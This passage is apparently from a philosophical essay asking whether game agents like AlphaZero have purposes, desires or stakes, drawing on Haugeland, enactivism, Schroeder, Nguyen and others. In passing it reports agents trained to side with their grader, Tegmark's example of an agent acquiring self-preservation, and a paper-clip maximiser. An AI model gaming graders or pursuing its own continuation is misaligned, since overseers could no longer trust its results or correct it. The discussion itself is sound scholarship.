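- *Self-organising*: the aim gives rise to smaller goals and guides how the person divides limited time and energy between them.
- *A life aim*: the person can never complete it, so it keeps supplying new things to work towards.

A companion paper by the same psychologists adds that a purpose provides a sense of meaning. The John Templeton Foundation's *Psychology of Purpose* (2018) has a stricter definition, which also requires the aim to engage with some part of the world beyond the self. A player who lived only to become champion might meet the looser definition but not this one.

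AlphaZero meets some of these requirements too easily. Winning is central to it because it has no other aim. It may also have small, temporary goals that serve winning, such as a particular checkmate. But a person's purpose shows mainly in how they choose between things they care about. The bereaved runner gives up sleep and holidays to train, whereas AlphaZero has nothing comparable to give up. It sacrifices a queen only to improve its chance of winning the same game, and nothing carries over from that game to the next.

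Kashdan and McKnight think someone with a purpose in life should be able to explain their goals and how these fit their values, and should act on those values from day to day. They don't think it is enough to ask people whether their lives have a purpose. A language model could easily supply the explanation, so evidence that it has a purpose would have to come from what it does.

### Giving a damn

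The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) reconstructs the argument behind the remark, which was about language. To follow a story about guilt or humiliation, a reader has to grasp why such things matter. Haugeland thought that only someone who cares about who they are can grasp that. The machines of the time had no personality, so nothing could matter to them.

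Haugeland made an exception for a few narrow activities, including chess. In *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981), he describes formal games as self-contained, so even a fire in the building doesn't change which moves are legal. A machine can therefore play chess well without caring about anything, and AlphaZero's strength is no evidence against Haugeland. For the same reason, there is no particular reason to expect that rewarding an agent for winning will make it care.

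Haugeland was wary of the claim that a machine could behave exactly as if it cared without actually caring. If a robot seemed disappointed, embarrassed or ambitious at the right moments, a sceptic would need some further test for what was missing. Haugeland thought it more likely that machines would never even *seem* to have the full range of human common sense and values.

Language models have since weakened that prediction, at least for common sense. One of Haugeland's examples was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", where a reader has to know that "it" means the raincoat, not the bathtub. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT gets this right and can explain why. Lemelin still denies that such models understand what they read, arguing that caring changes what understanding is, rather than being an extra component on top of it. This position is hard to test, since no answer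 from a model could count against it.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* objects to Haugeland that a system could simulate this kind of personal involvement without having it, as an actor can convincingly play a jealous husband without being jealous. If that is right, a machine might understand stories without caring, but the objection doesn't show that it cares. AlphaZero doesn't even simulate caring. Once trained, it plays the next game the same way whether it has just won or lost, and it resigned games in training by applying a numerical threshold.

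*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* discusses Haugeland's later work, in which he describes a more specific kind of caring. A chess player is committed to the standards that make the game what it is. If a rook seems to have moved diagonally, she will try to find out what went wrong and, if she can't, give up the game. With AlphaZero, the program that contains the rules enforces them. MuZero's search has no such program, and it put stones on occupied points and continued after the game was over.

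A programmer could easily make a chess program stop and object to illegal moves, so objecting isn't enough for commitment. Haugeland thinks a committed person also has something at stake. Lemelin quotes Haugeland's example of scientists who have to abandon a discipline that doesn't work, and with it their understanding of who they are professionally.

### Something to lose

According to *enactivism*, a school of thought that grew partly out of the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. A living cell makes its own membrane, which holds together the chemistry the cell needs to keep making the membrane. If this process stops, the cell dies. Some events are therefore good or bad for the cell regardless of what any observer thinks of them. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium because the bacterium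 uses it to stay alive.

Survival is all or nothing, so the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo added a condition for things to go better or worse for an organism. It must also register that it is drifting towards danger and act to avoid it. A bacterium does this in a simple way when it swims away from a poison. On this view, things can go better or worse for the bacterium but not for AlphaZero, even though the bacterium has no concepts.

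Game agents do learn to avoid death inside their games. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, discuss the physicist Max Tegmark's example of a program that controls a character who has to save sheep from a wolf. Tegmark says the program acquires the goal of self-preservation, because a dead character can't save any sheep. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the program has only learned which sequence of moves scores best, and would not avoid a new kind of predator.

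Agents that train on many levels are more capable than this reply implies. The CoinRun agent dodged monsters in levels it had never seen, which a fixed sequence of moves could not do. But an enactivist could accept this and still say that the agent has nothing at stake, because the network that controls the character remains intact when the character dies.

An engineer might try to add stakes by building a robot that has to find a charger before its battery runs out. Enactivists can answer that a flat battery doesn't destroy the robot, so its charge level matters only because its designer made it matter. An animal that starves is dead, whereas somebody can recharge the robot a year later and it will work as before.

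A more serious difficulty is that people's purposes often have little to do with staying alive. A hunger striker risks death for a cause, and the bereaved runner might keep training even after running began to damage her health. Some enactivists reply that a way of life can also maintain itself. Her habits, friendships and self-image support her running, and running helps maintain them, so she could lose this identity even if her body were safe.

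That reply makes the account more plausible as applied to people, but also makes biology less important. If a self-sustaining pattern of habits can have stakes, an artificial agent might have them too, provided its continued existence as that agent depended on what it did. AlphaZero doesn't meet even this broader condition, because its weights stay on the disk whether it plays well, badly or not at all.

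### Desire without further learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposes a condition that a game agent comes much closer to meeting. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he observes that a desire usually moves a person to act, brings pleasure when satisfied, and makes its object a reward that shapes later behaviour. He argues that only the connection with reward is essential. In his view, to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward in one's own learning.

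Suppose a father wants his daughter to be happy. When he sees her laugh, his brain produces a signal that strengthens whatever he did to make her laugh. On Schroeder's theory, his desire consists in this response. He would still have the desire if he were too tired to act on it or too depressed to enjoy her laughter.

AlphaZero has something similar during training, since winning makes it more likely to play the same way again. But the network never receives the result as an input, so the case for calling this *AlphaZero's* desire is much stronger if "AlphaZero" includes the program that scores the games and adjusts the weights.

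Schroeder's theory ties desire to a standing capacity to learn from rewards. A sleeping person keeps their desires because they can still learn from rewards when they wake up. AlphaZero lost this capacity when its training ended, so on this theory it had no desire to win any of its games against Stockfish. On Butlin's account, it did have the goal of winning, because its past learning is enough.

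Schroeder's theory seems too strict here. Imagine a woman who permanently loses the ability to learn from rewards but still misses her son, plans to visit him and weeps when the visit is cancelled. Most people would say she wants to see him. A defender could reply that the brain's reward signals also affect mood and motivation, so nobody could lose them and stay like this. But if so, a person's desires seem to depend on several connected processes, of which learning is only one. In AlphaZero, turning off the learning process doesn't change how it plays.

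An agent can sometimes keep learning after its weights are fixed. A recurrent agent that receives its reward as an input can use its memory to work out which actions are rewarded and change its behaviour accordingly. Such an agent might keep something like a desire, in Schroeder's sense, after training ends.

### Taking up a game by choice

An hour before a game of chess, most players have no interest in trapping a king. The philosopher Bernard Suits based his definition of playing a game on this oddity. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, quotes the short version: "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon runner could reach the finish sooner by taxi, but she accepts the rule against taxis because without it there would be no race.

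Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for playing. In *achievement play*, a person wants to win, either for its own sake or for something like prize money. In *striving play*, a person takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. For example, Nguyen and his wife are evenly matched at racquetball, and he tries as hard as he can to win during each game. But if a professional offered lessons to him alone, he might reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the games one-sided.

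Winning is then a *disposable end*, which a player adopts at the start of a game and drops afterwards. During the game, though, the player has to treat winning almost as if nothing else mattered. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept giving his father money so that he could bankrupt him again. The story is funny because the boy let his reason for playing interfere with how he played.

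AlphaZero also sometimes prolongs won games, but only because its training doesn't reward faster wins. Otherwise it resembles Nguyen's player in the middle of a game, when winning is the only aim. But it has no life outside the game from which it could have adopted that aim, and it can't give it up. It also doesn't accept the rules as obstacles, the way a person who could cheat but decides not to does, because its search considers only legal moves.

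Lantz, a game designer, argued in 2024 that such programs don't play games at all. A person who follows a card printed with the best blackjack strategy is playing blackjack, but the card isn't. Lantz regards Go programs as enormously complicated strategies of this kind. The casino does play, because it decides to offer the game, notices the results and can change its approach or stop.

Lantz connects this to the ring attack on KataGo. The program kept losing to a weak opponent because, he argues, it couldn't see the game it was in or notice that it was losing. KataGo's developers could do both, and Lantz expected them to fix the weakness easily. In his view, their noticing, caring and deciding is what playing a game looks like.

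The repairs were much harder than that, even for developers who noticed the losses and cared about them. KataGo's trouble with rings must therefore come partly from an inadequate concept of a living group, and not only from a lack of caring.

Lantz's own examples make it hard to say what a player needs. He counts a dog playing fetch as a player, and also a small child who barely understands the rules. Neither is likely to have much of a concept of games or of winning, but both have an interest in the activity that can start, fade and compete with other interests. The dog, for example, may drop the stick when it smells food. AlphaZero could not lose interest in chess unless it had at least one other thing to do.

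However, purpose may not require choosing the aim. Kashdan and McKnight suggest that a purpose can develop in three ways: through long exploration, an upheaval such as a bereavement, or imitation of other people. The runner didn't choose the event that gave her an aim, and a child may absorb one from a parent. Both could still question the aim later and keep it or give it up. The ability to do so seems a fairer requirement than choosing the aim at the outset, and AlphaZero doesn't meet it either.

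### Desires that reach beyond the board

Jebari and Lundborg describe the narrowness of AlphaZero's aim more exactly. They say an agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that outcome about. A desire is *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that lettuce is nearby, it produces a new desire to eat the lettuce.

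On this account, AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. This desire can produce smaller ones, such as the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but all of them concern the board. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess *matches*, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

They then argue that AlphaZero could never acquire broader desires by itself, however intelligent it became. Someone who thinks it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking can't settle whether to *want* rain. New desires have to come from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. Since the desires AlphaZero derives from its desire to win are always narrower than that desire, more knowledge of chess would never lead it to want anything broader.

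People seem to provide a counterexample. A girl might learn chess to please her grandfather, come to love it, and spend her life teaching it in prisons. Her narrow desire has apparently grown into a broad one. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that, unlike AlphaZero, she already had broad desires, for affection and for new experiences, that led her from one stage to the next.

The argument's claim about which desire AlphaZero has is less secure. AlphaZero outputs only moves, evaluations and the like, so its behaviour could not reveal a desire to win matches. No one can give it beliefs about how to persuade people, either. Jebari and Lundborg hold that we should attribute desires where this helps to predict behaviour, but attributing the narrow desire leads us to predict the same moves as attributing the broad one.

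They also rule out only a specialised agent that becomes general through its own self-improvement. Further training is an outside influence that can change what an agent pursues, as it did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. The tendency they found, to side with the grader, can direct behaviour in any task with a grader.

A productive desire has much of the structure of a purpose, because it generates goals in one situation after another. But Jebari and Lundborg's example of a very productive desire is the desire to make as many paper clips as possible. An agent with this desire would organise everything it did around one central aim that it could never complete. It might meet the Templeton Foundation's requirement of engagement with the world beyond the self, depending on what counts as productive. If this agent still lacks a purpose, then purpose requires more than organising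 behaviour around a central aim. Presumably the paper clips would also have to *mean* something to the agent, which is the issue Haugeland raised.

### Agents that set their own goals

Some researchers build agents that choose their own goals. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main forms of *intrinsic motivation*, in which an agent generates its own rewards. These rewards may be for finding something new, improving its model of the world, or achieving goals it has set itself. A chess program with the last kind of motivation might set itself the goal of getting a knight to the far corner, practise until it succeeds, and then choose a harder goal.

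Such an agent would improve on AlphaZero in one respect, because pursuing many goals requires it to represent the current one separately from its general skill at moving the pieces. Researchers could switch the goal and see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. An agent that could achieve enough different goals would also come closer to meeting the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues.

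Another approach rewards an agent for keeping its options open. *Empowerment* measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. For a single action $a$ taken in situation $s$, it is

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(s'; a \mid s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $I$ is the number of bits that the action and its result share. The agent's choice of probabilities $p(a)$ is whichever makes this number largest. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is just the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different results. An agent that can step in four directions from the middle of a room has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the end of a corridor, three of its moves bump into walls and leave it where it is, so it has only two possible results and 1 bit. An agent that sought empowerment would leave the dead end without any reward for doing so. In Sokoban, looking far enough ahead, it would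 also have a reason not to push boxes into corners.

Zhou and colleagues propose that an agent should seek this kind of control over its own knowledge. Their example is an agent that learns to play melodies and stores what it learns as small programs. It might notice that "go up" and "go down" are both cases of "move in a direction" and merge them. It would favour collections of programs it could rework in many different, predictable ways, because it doesn't know which melody will come next.

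These methods would let an agent form goals that nobody had listed, which OpenAI Five did not have to do for its goals about towers. But Zhou and colleagues point out that intrinsic motivation still means maximising a reward. The agent picks its goals by a standard its designers set, much as people pick theirs by a standard that came from evolution.

The goals also tend not to last. An agent that earns rewards for novelty or progress loses its reason to pursue a goal once it has mastered it. Kashdan and McKnight describe the same problem in people. Many purposes begin with curiosity, but most curiosity passes, and to turn it into a purpose a person has to reflect on what they have found and make it part of how they see themselves. An agent that moved from one self-chosen target to the next would have something like a series of hobbies. To get closer to a purpose, it would need to keep some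 aims even when easier rewards were available, and use those aims to choose its next targets. Researchers could test for this by offering the agent easier rewards.

### Where consciousness comes in

Several of these requirements do not include conscious experience. Jebari and Lundborg say outright that agency doesn't require it, and their definition of desire applies even to a thermostat. Schroeder's theory requires a reward signal but no feeling of pleasure. Enactivists can call a bacterium an agent without supposing that it feels anything, though some think life and feeling are closely related.

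In striving play, as Nguyen describes it, players take up a game largely for the experience of deciding and struggling, so an agent without experience could not have that reason to play. Lantz leaves the question open but speculates that consciousness may have evolved to stop intelligent creatures from getting stuck inside games.

Haugeland treated consciousness and caring as separate things a machine might lack. He observed that nobody could explain what consciousness was, so nobody could be sure either that understanding required it or that machines would never have it. Kashdan and McKnight don't include consciousness in their definition of purpose, but they were writing about people and could take it for granted.

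It is difficult to say what it means for an aim to *matter* to an agent. It could mean that the agent gives up other things for the aim, returns to it after setbacks and reorganises its plans around it, all of which experiments can test. It could also mean that success and failure feel like something to the agent, which nobody knows how to test for in a machine. In people the two usually occur together, but someone with severe depression may go on caring for a sick parent, arranging every day around it, and report that none of it feels as if it matters.

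We don't have to choose between these meanings in AlphaZero's case, because it has nothing to give up for winning and no setbacks to return from. We would have to choose for an agent that kept to some of its own aims for years, even when this hindered its others. Those aims would matter to it in the first sense, but whether they mattered in the second would still be an open question.
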